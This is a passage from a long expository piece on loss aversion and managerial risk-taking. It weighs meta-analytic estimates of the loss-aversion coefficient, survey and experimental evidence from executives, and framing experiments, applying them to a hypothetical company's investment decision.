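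Suppose the board has already put the project into next year's plan and expects an even chance of $90 million or $65 million. If it goes ahead, there is a one-in-four chance that it gets $90 million when it might have had $65 million, and the same chance of the reverse. With linear values, these comparisons are worth 6.25 − 6.25λ. If it cancels the project, its $75 million is $15 million less than the higher outcome and $10 million more than the lower one, which is worth 5 − 7.5λ, so going ahead is better at any λ.

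If a board expected to leave things as they were, its reference point would be a sure $75 million and its threshold would be 1.5, the same as the first analyst's. (Kőszegi and Rabin also count the value of the money itself. If that has the same weight as the feelings of gain and loss, the threshold rises to 2.) So a loss-averse board might refuse to approve a project that it would also refuse to cancel. A proposal's place in the budget could affect the decision as much as its wording.

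### Two averages, two decisions

Estimating λ requires gambles that mix gains and losses, because λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss. In a simple test, researchers fix the possible loss at $10 and ask how large an equally likely gain would have to be for a person to accept the gamble. Someone who requires at least $20 has a λ of 2, if value is linear in the size of gains and losses.

Finance researchers still use Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 in simulations. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) reports that this figure is the median for only 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast. They answered questions about gambles in three sessions, and no money depended on their answers.

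Brown and colleagues set out to replace this figure with one from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. They looked for every empirical paper that estimated a loss-aversion coefficient and found 607 estimates in 150 papers. Just over half of the studies were laboratory experiments and about half used people from universities, but others covered farmers, stock prices, television game shows and, in one case, monkeys. The statistical model gave more weight to precise estimates and accounted for some papers supplying dozens of them. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), reports a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

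Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, were much more selective, using only published experiments with mixed gambles for which they could get the original data. This left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to all the data, rather than averaging the published figures, and found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.31.

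The table shows how each λ would affect the choice of a manager who measures gains and losses from the $75 million forecast and values them in proportion to their size. Refusing the investment has a value of zero.

| λ | Value of investing | Decision | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weight) | 2.5 | Invest | 40% |
| 1.31 | 0.95 | Invest | 47% |
| 1.955 | −2.3 | Refuse | 57% |
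| 2.25 | −3.75 | Refuse | 60% |

A curved value function is unlikely to reconcile the two averages. A manager with a λ of 1.31 would reject the project only if the exponent α were below about 0.67. Both averages still imply some departure from risk neutrality. Even the manager with a λ of 1.31 would reject a project with a 45% chance of success, though it would gain $1.25 million on average.

It is hard to say which average is the better guide. Walasek and colleagues chose gambles with the same form as the project and fitted one model throughout, which removes differences that come only from the analysts' methods. But they had only 19 estimates, and these varied a good deal. Brown and colleagues include far more estimates but mix different definitions of λ. They also checked whether journals prefer papers that find strong loss aversion. Unpublished papers reported a λ about 0.27 lower than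 published ones, or roughly 1.7, though the difference was not statistically significant. A λ of 1.7 would still be high enough to reject the project.

Even with a narrow interval around the mean, loss aversion in any one setting is also uncertain. A quarter of the 607 estimates were below 1.34 and a quarter were above 2.375, and the features of the studies explained only 14.4% of the variation. An earlier meta-analysis of consumers' brand choices, which Brown and colleagues describe, estimated 1.49 with its basic model, below the threshold, and 1.73 with a fuller one, above it.

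A few very loss-averse people can also raise the average λ substantially. In the 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median of their subjects' coefficients, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. If a board votes on the project, the median director's λ matters more than the board's mean λ.

Some of the disagreement may come from the units. If researchers allow gains and losses to have different exponents, λ depends on whether they measure money in dollars or cents. With exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2 in dollars becomes 1.26 in cents, although the person's choices are the same. Walasek and colleagues avoided this problem by using one exponent for both.

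### Half of Americans may not be loss-averse

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, found that only about half of Americans are loss-averse, even though both averages are above 1. They ran three surveys with a total of 3,000 adults, chosen to represent the US population, and paid people according to their choices.

One question in the main survey of 1,000 people offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses $1 on average, and if value is linear in gains and losses, only someone with a λ below 0.83 should want it, but 60% accepted. In a nearly identical online survey of 437 University of Pittsburgh students, 28% accepted. The researchers had also asked 87 experts to predict the results. Their average guess was 31% for the students, close to the actual rate, and 30% for the general population, half the actual rate.

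Because a single bet can't distinguish loss aversion from a curved value function, the survey asked each person 20 questions. Some involved only gains, some only losses and some both, and a computer chose each question based on the earlier answers. By this measure, 57% of the main sample were loss-tolerant. With a set of ten questions, the share was 47% in that sample and 55% in an earlier survey. Among students, the share ranged from 16% to 32%.

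Careless answers don't explain this result. People who answer carelessly accept about half of all bets, good or bad, and so can look loss-tolerant. But 60% is more than half, and when Chapman and colleagues surveyed people again about six months later, 71% of those who had been loss-tolerant still were. A general taste for gambling doesn't explain the result either. Respondents did receive points to cover their possible losses, and people may gamble freely with money an experimenter has just given them, which economists call the house-money effect. But respondents were cautious when they had nothing to lose. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, though the gamble is worth $7.50 on average.

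Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which the survey measured with nine reasoning questions. The lowest-scoring third of the sample accepted 60% of the mixed bets that lose money on average, while the top third accepted 35%. The top third also accepted fewer of the bets that make money on average, 65% compared with 74%. Neither group came close to risk neutrality, and fewer than 2% of people chose the option with the higher expected value in more than 18 of the 20 questions.

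Chapman and colleagues suggest that earlier research missed so much loss tolerance because it used students and lists of bets that gave people no chance to reveal it. One earlier survey of the general population offered 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, and reported a median λ of 2.38. Lists like this one may explain why Chapman and colleagues' results conflict with those of Brown and colleagues, who found higher values of λ in general-population studies than in student ones.

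The students may be the better comparison for the company's board, because executives are mostly graduates. Among the survey's respondents under 35 with a college education, only 31% were loss-tolerant, and Chapman and colleagues mention a study of financial professionals and investors in which the more educated were more loss-averse. In the general population, by contrast, only a third of people had a λ above 1.23, so with straight-line values no more than a third would refuse the project after reading the forecast description. If these results carry over, a board of executives is more likely than a random group of Americans to include people who change their minds between the two descriptions.

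### The conditions under which people are loss-averse

Some psychologists doubt that λ is a stable trait. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) asked people whether they would play a gamble with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500, and only 45% said yes. If value is linear in gains and in losses, the others must have had a λ above 4. In *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, Ert and Erev (2013) compare this result with their own earlier experiment, in which 78% of people chose the same gamble over "$0 with certainty".

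The sums and the odds are the same in both versions. In the first, refusing means staying out of a game, while in the second people have to choose between two options, neither of which is the default. Different people answered the two questions, years apart, so something else could have caused the difference in their answers. Ert and Erev therefore gave both wordings to the same students, with real money. The gamble was an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agoras (about $2.70). When asked whether they would play it, 32% agreed, but 49% chose it when the other option was a certain payoff of zero.

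The effect disappeared when the same money was expressed in larger units. One Israeli shekel is 100 agoras, and when the gamble was for 10 shekels instead of 1,000 agoras, 53% agreed to play and 52% chose it over a sure payoff of zero. So people showed loss aversion only when refusing was the status quo and the numbers were large.

To address the house-money objection, Ert and Everev paid another group of students for a separate experiment and let them lose some of those earnings. The students chose between an even chance of winning or losing 10 shekels and an even chance of winning or losing 20. Anyone with a λ above 1 and linear values should prefer the smaller bet, but 58% chose the larger one. When the experimenters added 20 shekels to every outcome, so that nobody could lose, the share fell to 31%. The students took more risk when they could lose money, the opposite of what loss aversion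 implies.

In further experiments, loss aversion appeared with high stakes but not low ones. When bets were presented in a list, people looked loss-averse if the bet at which an unbiased person would start accepting was near the bottom of the list in value, but not if it was in the middle. Long sessions without feedback also produced loss aversion, but not when some of the choices were between options with clearly different expected values. Ert and Erev suggest that people fall back on simple rules, such as avoiding the worst outcome, when they lose little by doing so.

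A board deciding on the $10 million project meets several of these conditions. The stakes are high, refusing usually means leaving things as they are, and the directors may not learn for years whether they chose well. The experiments that cast doubt on loss aversion as a general law therefore give some reason to expect it in boardrooms. However, a clearly positive net present value in the proposal should make the cost of following a simple rule harder to ignore, which makes loss aversion less likely.

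The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued more broadly in 2018 that losses do not generally outweigh gains. Much of the case for loss aversion comes from the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) summarizes the criticism that inertia could produce the same behavior. Chapman and colleagues' results give this criticism some support because, although most respondents showed an endowment effect, its strength was unrelated to their loss aversion in bets. The psychologist Eldad Yechiam reexamined the early studies behind Kahneman and Tversky's assumption of loss aversion and concluded in 2019 that people in them gave extra weight to very large losses, but often not to smaller ones.

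Inertia alone can't explain why a board would say no to the first analyst and yes to the second. Refusing the company's project means doing nothing under either description, so inertia would lead the board to refuse both times.

Defenders of loss aversion replied that it has limits but is real. Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann reported in 2020 that people show it even for small amounts of money, and *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* also disputes that it depends on high stakes. Critics answered that the method in the 2020 study, like others of its kind, is biased toward finding loss aversion. Chapman and colleagues describe a common test with this bias, in which people accept or decline each bet in a series, and the only bet that could reveal loss tolerance is the worst on the list.

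The small-stakes dispute matters more for psychology than for companies. Critics concentrate on small bets because ordinary caution could explain why people avoid large losses. But such caution explains very little of a $1 billion company's refusal to risk $10 million. Bets of a few dollars can't show whether directors react to the number of dollars or to the share of the company at risk.

Managers learn about risks partly from experience instead of from printed odds. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, reanalyzed the available studies that compare these two ways of learning. They found no credible difference in loss aversion, but few of the studies had used gambles that mix gains and losses.

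### Refusing a sure gain

Oprea also questioned whether these choices have much to do with risk. In the experiment, people valued sets of 100 boxes, each containing some amount of money. For a lottery, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. For what Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, it paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100. If 50 boxes contain $16 and 50 contain minus $10, the lottery is a mixed gamble, but the mirror pays exactly $3, so nobody has a good reason to prefer receiving nothing.

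People treated lotteries and mirrors in much the same way. The lotteries produced estimates of λ between 1.5 and nearly 2, in line with earlier research, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors. People who made the errors prospect theory describes, including misweighting probabilities, more strongly in lotteries also tended to make them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of subjects showed these errors in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when a value is hard to work out.

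A mirror of the company's project would pay half of $15 million minus half of $10 million, which comes to a certain $2.5 million. Since no loss is possible, a manager who turned it down would be failing to work out the total after seeing a large negative amount, not acting out of fear of losing money.

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, a 2025 reply by Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu, argues that the experiment confused its subjects. It reports that 75% of them made at least one error on questions that checked whether they understood the rules. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the research blog Data Colada that 21% of all subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. People who answer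 at random tend to land near the middle of the scale, which makes them overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. Confusion alone can therefore produce part of the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Wu ran a simpler experiment in which subjects chose between two options and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among the same error-free subjects, the mean valuation of mirrors still differed from the correct value in every task, including the two that measure loss aversion, and valuations of lotteries and mirrors were still correlated. The two sides' findings are compatible because most people who understood the rules valued the mirrors correctly, while the rest usually erred in the direction prospect theory predicts. But if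 the typical careful subject is loss-averse about lotteries and not about mirrors, mistakes in adding up can't fully explain loss aversion.

Who is right may not matter for a psychologist's description of behavior. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that similar patterns occur without risk, but takes this as support for prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had derived the theory partly from how people perceive brightness and temperature, which also involves no risk, and had never claimed that the resulting choices were rational. The argument over which choices are mistakes continued in 2026, when Bernheim and co-authors tested whether people's own uncertainty about their decisions identifies the ones they could improve, and *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* responded to that part of their work.

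The two explanations do lead to different predictions for the company. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) builds complexity into the valuation of a gamble by subtracting a cost from its expected utility:

*V* = expected utility − *c*,

where *c* depends on how the probability is spread over the possible outcomes. In the simplest case, it depends only on how many different outcomes there are. Refusing the project leads to one outcome and investing leads to two, so a risk-neutral manager who disliked the extra complexity by more than $2.5 million would refuse. However, the project has two outcomes with even odds in both analysts' descriptions, and the cost is the same each time. This manager, like the inert one, would refuse after reading either description. To explain a change of mind, the model would need something that moves with the wording, as the reference point does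 in prospect theory.

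## What executives say they would accept

Few of the people in the studies of λ had ever approved a factory. Ralph Swalm instead questioned about 100 business executives on hypothetical gambles with company money, and described the results in *Utility Theory: Insights into Risk Taking* (1966), a Harvard Business Review article. From each executive's answers, he plotted a curve of how much they valued gains and losses of different sizes.

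Curves like these come from a series of questions. An interviewer gives two amounts arbitrary scores, say 0 for no change and 10 for a gain of $1 million, and asks what certain gain would be exactly as attractive as an even chance of $1 million or nothing. If the executive says $300,000, that amount scores 5. The interviewer then describes a gamble with an even chance of gaining $1 million or losing some amount, and asks what loss would make it exactly as attractive as doing nothing. If the answer is $400,000, that loss scores −10. A risk-neutral executive would answer $500,000 to the first question and $1 million to the second, and their points would lie on a straight line.

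Smith cites Swalm's work as evidence that managers in the same company can differ considerably. The size of the differences can be estimated from *Two-Piece Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (1978), in which Fishburn and Kochenberger refitted 13 of Swalm's curves with one line for gains and another for losses. The ratio of the two slopes, which is roughly a λ, had a median of 2.6, a little above Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. The ratios ranged from 0.8 to 14.8, and both extremes came from the same group of executives in Swalm's study. The executive with a ratio of 0.8 would invest in the $10 million project after reading the forecast description and the one with a ratio of 14.8 would refuse, so the company's decision would depend on which of them received the proposal. The individual ratios are rough, since some curves had only two or three points on the loss side.

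Several executives told Swalm that they knew their choices weren't best for the company but thought them best for their own careers. Their curves therefore reflect both how they feel about a loss to the company and how they expect that loss to affect them personally. Almost every later survey has the same problem.

### Losses that hurt and losses that ruin

Ten of the 13 curves showed the reflection effect. In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) looked for the risk-seeking half of that effect in a much larger group. They recruited 237 managers from 53 companies in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands, and 224 gave usable answers.

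A computer offered each manager a series of choices with equal expected values. The first was between a certain loss of, say, $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. If the manager gambled, the program made the larger loss more likely and added a possible gain to keep the averages equal. At the far end, the alternative to losing $10 was a 95% chance of losing $20 and a 5% chance of winning $180. The researchers assumed that a loss of *x* weighs *x*^α, as in prospect theory, and that gains don't reduce the risk. A manager who is indifferent when the chance of the double loss is *p* then satisfies

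*d*^α = *p*(2*d*)^α, so α = log(1/*p*)/log 2,

where *d* is the certain loss. An α below 1 means risk seeking. By this measure 158 of the 224 managers, or 71%, were risk-seeking for losses that would not threaten the company.

Some managers imagined the money was their own, while others decided for their company, with the amounts multiplied by 1,000 or 100,000. Laughhunn and colleagues compared the spread of α across their five groups, found no statistically significant difference, and concluded that the context didn't matter. But a simple count of risk-seekers suggests that it may have.

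| Whose money | Typical certain loss | Managers | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | $10 to $100 | 122 | 82% |
| The company's | $10,000 to $100,000 | 27 | 63% |
| The company's | $1 million to $2 million | 75 | 55% |

The figure for both company groups together was 57%, compared with 82%. If the managers were otherwise alike, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. They weren't quite alike, because the last group contained many vice presidents, and senior managers put more weight on large losses than junior ones did. Still, 71% probably overstates how many managers would gamble with a company's money to avoid a certain loss.

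The 75 managers in the last group also faced a version in which the worst outcome was a loss of $20 million, enough to cause a cash crisis and perhaps bankruptcy. This time 48, or 64%, were risk-averse. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this 64% as having "switched", although 34 managers had already been risk-averse. The figures in the text imply that 21 managers, about half of those who had been risk-seeking, became risk-averse, while 7 went the other way.

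A risk-neutral manager could have done the same, because the costs of bankruptcy would make the gamble worse on average than the certain loss. The larger group's willingness to gamble on ordinary losses is harder to defend, though it cost their imaginary companies nothing on average. It suggests that many of them would gamble if given the second analyst's description.

### What managers mean by risk

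When executives call a project risky, they may not mean that its outcomes vary widely. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) draws mainly on Zur Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and on a study by Kenneth MacCrimmon and Donald Wehrung, who interviewed 129 executives in Canada and the United States and surveyed another 509. March and Shapira concluded that managers give little attention to estimated probabilities, watch critical performance targets closely, and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling.

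In these interviews, managers did not count good outcomes as risk, however uncertain those outcomes were. When Shapira asked executives to evaluate uncertain prospects, 80% wanted to know the worst outcome or the maximum loss. Most thought someone should quantify risk but said they wouldn't do it themselves. In a later survey of 700 managers for Shapira's *Risk Taking*, executives built scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. *Managerial risk interpretations*, a study of 155 managers in oil and gas, banking and software, found that each industry stressed different aspects of risk.

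March and Shapira's point about targets could explain why the company that lost its customer might decide differently after hearing each analyst. If the board's target is last year's $100 million, refusing the project guarantees a miss, and only investing offers a chance of getting close. Attention to the worst outcome could not explain a switch, because the lowest figure is $65 million in both descriptions, and a board that looked only at that figure would refuse either way.

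In *What Is Risk to Managers?*, Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg (2023) tested some of these ideas on 4,287 chief executives of small and medium-sized Danish companies. Each executive saw one hypothetical investment with a worst case, a base case and a best case, along with the likelihood of each case, the net gain or loss, the yearly rate of return and the number of years to break even. The researchers drew the figures at random and scaled the amounts to the size of the executive's company. The executives then rated how risky and how attractive the investment was, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

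The Danish ratings of risk rose with the size of the investment and with the likelihood and severity of the worst case, but the upside made no detectable difference. This fits the older interviews. The effects of likelihood and severity seemed to add instead of multiply. In an expected value, raising the chance of failure by ten percentage points costs $100,000 when $1 million is at stake and $1 million when $10 million is at stake, but the ratings showed no sign that likelihood mattered more when the loss was larger.

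By contrast, attractiveness depended on the returns and likelihoods in all three cases, and the size of the investment had no effect on it. So the executives did use probabilities when they were given them, which makes March and Shapira's claim about insensitivity look too strong, at least for judgments of this kind. An executive can also consider a large project riskier without finding it less attractive. But the ratings had no consequences, and the executives didn't have to turn any project down.

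### A 75% chance of losing $100 million

In the most widely quoted survey on this subject, McKinsey questioned 1,586 people in 90 countries in February 2011. All of them had some part in investment decisions, and nearly two-thirds worked at companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. One question described a $100 million investment that might return $400 million, in present value, over three years, but might also lose the whole $100 million in the first year. McKinsey asked respondents for the highest chance of loss at which they would still invest.

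Success would bring a net gain of $300 million, so the investment breaks even on average when the chance of loss is 75%. Koller and colleagues reported that September that most respondents would accept only a 1% to 20% chance of loss. Lovallo and colleagues' 2020 article in the Harvard Business Review puts the average limit at 18%. In the passage that Conversable Economist quotes, only 9% of managers would accept a 40% or greater chance of loss. For a $10 million investment that might return $40 million, the average limit was 19%.

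The survey probably dates from 2011, although the 2020 article gives 2012. A second report, McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk*, describes the findings as "last year", and NC State's risk-management program, which summarized the report, dates it to August 2012.

An executive who accepts at most an 18% chance of loss would turn down the investment at 20%, even though it would make $220 million on average (80% of $300 million, less 20% of $100 million). About two-thirds of the same respondents said that their company spent too little on product development.

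Caution about the company's total wealth can't explain both averages. Under the exponential formula from decision analysis, a limit of 18% on the large investment implies a risk tolerance of about $58 million, while a limit of 19% on the small one implies about $6 million. No single company can have both, and for a company worth billions, both are far below the minimum that Smith derived from shareholders' interests.

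Loss aversion does better here, since it doesn't fade as the stakes shrink. If value is linear in gains and losses, a manager is indifferent when

(1 − *p*) × 300 = λ × *p* × 100, or *p* = 3/(3 + λ),

where *p* is the chance of loss.

| λ | Highest acceptable chance of loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 75% |
| 1.31 (Walasek and colleagues' mean) | 70% |
| 1.955 (Brown and colleagues' mean) | 61% |
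| 2.25 (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) | 57% |
| 4.5 | 40% |
| 13.7 | 18% |

A λ of 2 would give a limit of 60%. A limit of 18% requires a λ of almost 14, about the same as that of the steepest of the 13 curves from Swalm's study. The 91% of McKinsey's respondents whose limit was below 40% would need a λ above 4.5, while three-quarters of the published estimates that Brown and colleagues collected were below 2.4.

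The figure of 14 assumes that value is linear in money and that the odds are unweighted. With an α of 0.88, it falls to 12. Adding prospect theory's 1992 decision weights lowers it to about 7, because they count an 18% chance of a loss as about 24% and an 82% chance of a gain as only about 62%. That is still three times the λ that Tversky and Kahneman estimated with the same formulas, and their typical subject would have tolerated a 53% chance of loss.

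The "typical" risk-averse manager in McKinsey's second report is much less cautious than the survey respondents. This manager would invest $50 million in a project with a 50% chance of failing completely only if success returned almost $170 million. That is a gain of almost $120 million against a loss of $50 million, or a λ of about 2.4. A manager with that λ would accept a 56% chance of loss in the survey question. Koller and colleagues attribute the survey answers to loss aversion, but ordinary loss aversion explains only part of the gap between 75% and 18%.

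### Jobs and bonuses

Career risk is one possible explanation for the rest. Richard Thaler once asked 23 executives of a print-media company, each of whom ran an independent division, whether they would accept an investment with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million. Their chief executive was in the room, and only three raised their hands. Thaler then asked the chief executive how many of the projects he would want if they were all independent, and he said all of them. Together, the 23 projects would make $11.5 million on average, with about a 4.7% chance of losing money overall.

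Taken at face value, the managers' answers imply that 20 of the 23 had a λ above 2. But the managers gave another reason, according to Enterprise Garage's *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation*, which retells the story from Thaler's *Misbehaving*. A success might earn them praise or a bonus of up to three months' salary, while a failure might get them fired. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally should refuse that gamble if being fired would mean losing more than three months' pay.

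The same arithmetic can produce McKinsey's figure. Suppose a successful project brings a manager three months' salary and a failed one costs *m* months' salary. With no loss aversion at all, the manager's limit is 18% when

0.82 × 3 = 0.18 × *m*,

which makes *m* about 14. A manager who expected to lose their job over a failure, and to spend a little more than a year without pay before finding another, would give the average answer. Career risk could also explain why the limit hardly moved when the investment shrank to $10 million. The company's loss fell by nine-tenths, but the manager might lose the same job.

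McKinsey didn't ask about jobs in that question, so this shows only that the numbers fit. Thaler's evidence is a show of hands in front of colleagues and the boss, and people may have checked how others were voting before raising theirs. The managers also gave their explanation after the vote, when career risk was more comfortable to mention than timidity. Studies that change managers' pay or their exposure to blame can separate the two motives better than a survey.

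Oil executives, by contrast, were close to risk-neutral on average when Wehrung (1989) asked them about an imaginary joint exploration venture in *Risk Taking Over Gains and Losses*. The 113 executives came from companies in Houston and Calgary. Their imaginary company had already put $60 million into the venture. They could sell its share and exactly break even, or keep it and end up with a net gain or a net loss of $60 million. Wehrung asked for the lowest chance of the gain at which they would keep the share. The risk-neutral answer is 50%. About 39% of the executives wanted a higher chance, 28% answered exactly 50%, and 33% would accept a lower one. On average, their answers implied a λ only slightly above 1.

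In another version, the venture had a 75% chance of losing $60 million and a 25% chance of gaining $60 million, so it would lose $30 million on average. A manager with a λ of 2 and linear values would accept a certain loss of up to $37.5 million to get out. Wehrung's executives would accept a loss of only about $17 million on average. They may have been thinking like sellers, who have reason to name a high price. Wehrung also raises the possibility that some had written off the original $60 million and counted every outcome as a gain.

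McKinsey's explanation is that oil companies reward executives for the results of many wells, as many as 20 in one company, so a single dry hole does little harm to anyone's career. That fits the career-risk account. People who dislike dry holes may also leave the oil business, or years of drilling may teach executives to think in averages. In earlier work, Wehrung and MacCrimmon found that other executives were strongly risk-averse toward investments that mixed gains and losses, so the oil executives are probably the exception.

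### Doubts about the forecast and the question

Experienced managers know that the people who propose a project tend to be optimistic about it, so a respondent may have treated the $400 million as a sales pitch. If distrust of the payoff alone brought a manager with a λ of 2 down to accepting an 18% chance of loss, that manager would have to expect a return of only $144 million, which seems too cynical to be typical. Milder doubts about both the payoff and the odds could produce a similar answer. A manager with the same λ who expects half the promised return, $200 million, would tolerate a 33% chance of loss. If they also think the true chance of loss is twice the stated one, they would accept a stated chance of about 17%.

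Ordinary loss aversion and a fairly strong discount for optimism are together enough to produce the survey's average, without any concern for careers. A weakness of this explanation is that the question stipulated the payoff and asked the executives to name the odds themselves, so they must have carried the habit of discounting for optimism from real proposals into a hypothetical one. March and Shapira's interviews make that plausible, since managers who give little weight to probability estimates at work are unlikely to give them more weight in a questionnaire.

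The executives may also have named a chance of loss that sounded normal, perhaps 10% or 20%, without comparing the gain with the loss. Very few proposals reach a board with a stated 60% chance of losing everything. Mistaking the $400 million for profit on top of the original investment can't explain their low answers, because it would have raised the break-even chance of loss to 80% and made them look even more cautious.

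Asking the question with a different payoff would help to settle the matter. If the $100 million investment could return $1 billion, a manager with a λ of 13.7 would accept up to a 40% chance of loss, while one who was quoting a normal level of risk would still say something like 18%. Both versions that McKinsey reported had a return of four times the investment, so either kind of manager would produce the nearly identical averages of 18% and 19%.

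The two surveys also differed in procedure, which may matter. Wehrung's executives spent about four hours on the whole study and expected personal feedback. Wehrung interviewed most of them and raised any inconsistent answers. Even so, about one in five priced the ventures inconsistently, for instance by asking less for a venture than for a plainly worse one. McKinsey's respondents were answering a general survey about investment and had less reason to work out their answers carefully.

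### Choices that cost nothing

None of these executives could gain or lose money for themselves or their companies through their answers. This could bias the results in either direction. They might have chosen more risk than they would in practice because an imaginary loss doesn't hurt, or less because a cautious answer makes an executive look responsible. Laughhunn and colleagues warn that their managers were not a random sample and might behave differently in real choices.

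Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than the overall levels of caution it reports. If managers exaggerated their boldness when asked about a ruinous loss, they presumably did so for ordinary losses too, so the increase in caution between the two remains. The same reasoning applies to McKinsey's comparison of large and small investments. Its survey is decent evidence that executives are no less cautious when less is at stake. It is poor evidence that they would refuse a real project with a 20% chance of failure, since companies often approve projects with worse odds, usually without writing the odds down.

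The answer to a single question is also weak evidence that someone is cautious. MacCrimmon and Wehrung (1990), in *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives*, gave more than 500 top executives 13 measures of risk taking, based on theory, naturally occurring situations or attitudes. They could reduce the 13 measures to seven, but not to one. The most successful executives were the biggest risk takers. This might mean that risk taking leads to success, or that success makes people take more risks. The study could not include people who took large risks, failed and never became top executives, which is the outcome Thaler's managers feared.

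For the company with the lost customer, a more basic limit of these surveys is that they can't show whether the wording changes a manager's decision. Laughhunn and colleagues described choices as losses, while McKinsey described an investment from the position of a company that hadn't yet spent anything, and different executives answered questions about different gambles. Testing the effect of wording requires giving comparable managers the same project in different words.

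## Experiments that change how managers see an investment

A clean test of wording keeps the final outcomes and the odds the same, randomly assigns participants to descriptions, and uses participants who have experience with investment decisions. Few experiments do all three. Many change the investment as well as its description, and most use students.

### A $600,000 loss in different words

Sullivan (1997), in *Corporate Managers' Risky Behavior*, studied 72 senior finance managers at small and medium-sized manufacturers in New England, including 18 chief financial officers and 20 treasurers. They had worked for almost 22 years on average. Sullivan phoned 119 executives, 96 agreed to take part, and 72 mailed back their answers.

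The first of Sullivan's five experiments adapted Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to a company. Each manager read that their division expected to lose $600,000 next quarter and chose between two responses. One group read that the first response would save $200,000 for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all $600,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nothing. The other group read that the first response would lose $400,000 for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of losing nothing and a two-thirds chance of losing $600,000. Both groups faced the same choice, because saving $200,000 of an expected $600,000 loss still means losing $400,000.

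Among managers who read about savings, 37% chose the gamble, compared with 75% of those who read about losses. With about 35 managers in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 17 to 59 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The two groups also differed just as clearly in how strongly they said they preferred their choice.

Both responses lose $400,000 on average, so the experiment can't show how much expected value a manager would sacrifice because of a description.

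The experiment also does not test loss aversion directly, because λ has no effect on the choice when the outcomes are all gains or all losses. If prospect theory is right, diminishing sensitivity explains these managers' choices. The company that lost its large customer would face the same kind of all-loss choice after reading the second analyst's memo. The first analyst's memo describes a mixed gamble, which Sullivan's managers never faced. Their answers are therefore better evidence that a board would invest after the second memo than that it would refuse after the first.

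### Profits, revenues and costs

In the other four experiments, Sullivan changed more than the words. The table gives the amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Version | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 312 | 60% chance of 520, otherwise 0 | 22% |
| Profit | 226 | 60% chance of 290, otherwise 130 | 21% |
| Loss | 234 | 60% chance of 390, otherwise 0 | 76% |
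| Loss | 317 | 60% chance of 375, otherwise 230 | 74% |
| Profit from a product | 420 | 75% chance of 570, otherwise 0 | 12% |
| Extra research spending | 420 | 75% chance of 570, otherwise 0 | 38% |
| Profit when revenue is uncertain | 325 | 70% chance of 415, otherwise 115 | 22% |
| Profit when costs are uncertain | 325 | 70% chance of 415, otherwise 115 | 38% |
| Profit from a product | 70% chance of 384, otherwise 344 | 70% chance of 465, otherwise 155 | 14% |
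| Cost of waste disposal | 70% chance of 384, otherwise 344 | 70% chance of 465, otherwise 155 | 51% |

The first four rows come from one experiment, in which the same managers answered all four questions. Most avoided risk when they stood to make a profit and took it when they stood to make a loss, which is the reflection effect rather than a framing effect.

Costs and spending didn't produce the same reversal. Sullivan argues that managers see a cost as necessary to earn revenue, so they consider the two together and feel they are choosing among gains. On this view, only clear losses make them gamble. Waste disposal was an exception, with managers splitting evenly. This supports the explanation, since a company that cleans up to satisfy a regulator expects no revenue from it.

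The spending result is weaker evidence of caution than Sullivan suggests. The certain cost of $420,000 is lower than the gamble's average cost of $427,500, so the 62% of managers who chose the certain cost did what a risk-neutral manager would do. When the same figures were profits, the gamble was worth $7,500 more on average than the certain amount, and 88% of managers still turned it down.

Sullivan also focuses on whether most managers gambled, which hides a consistent pattern. In each of the three comparisons, more managers took the risk when the decision involved costs than when it involved profits or revenue. The gaps were 26, 17 and 38 percentage points, and the first and last are too large to attribute to chance. Considering costs made these managers more willing to take the risk, but usually not enough for a majority to do so.

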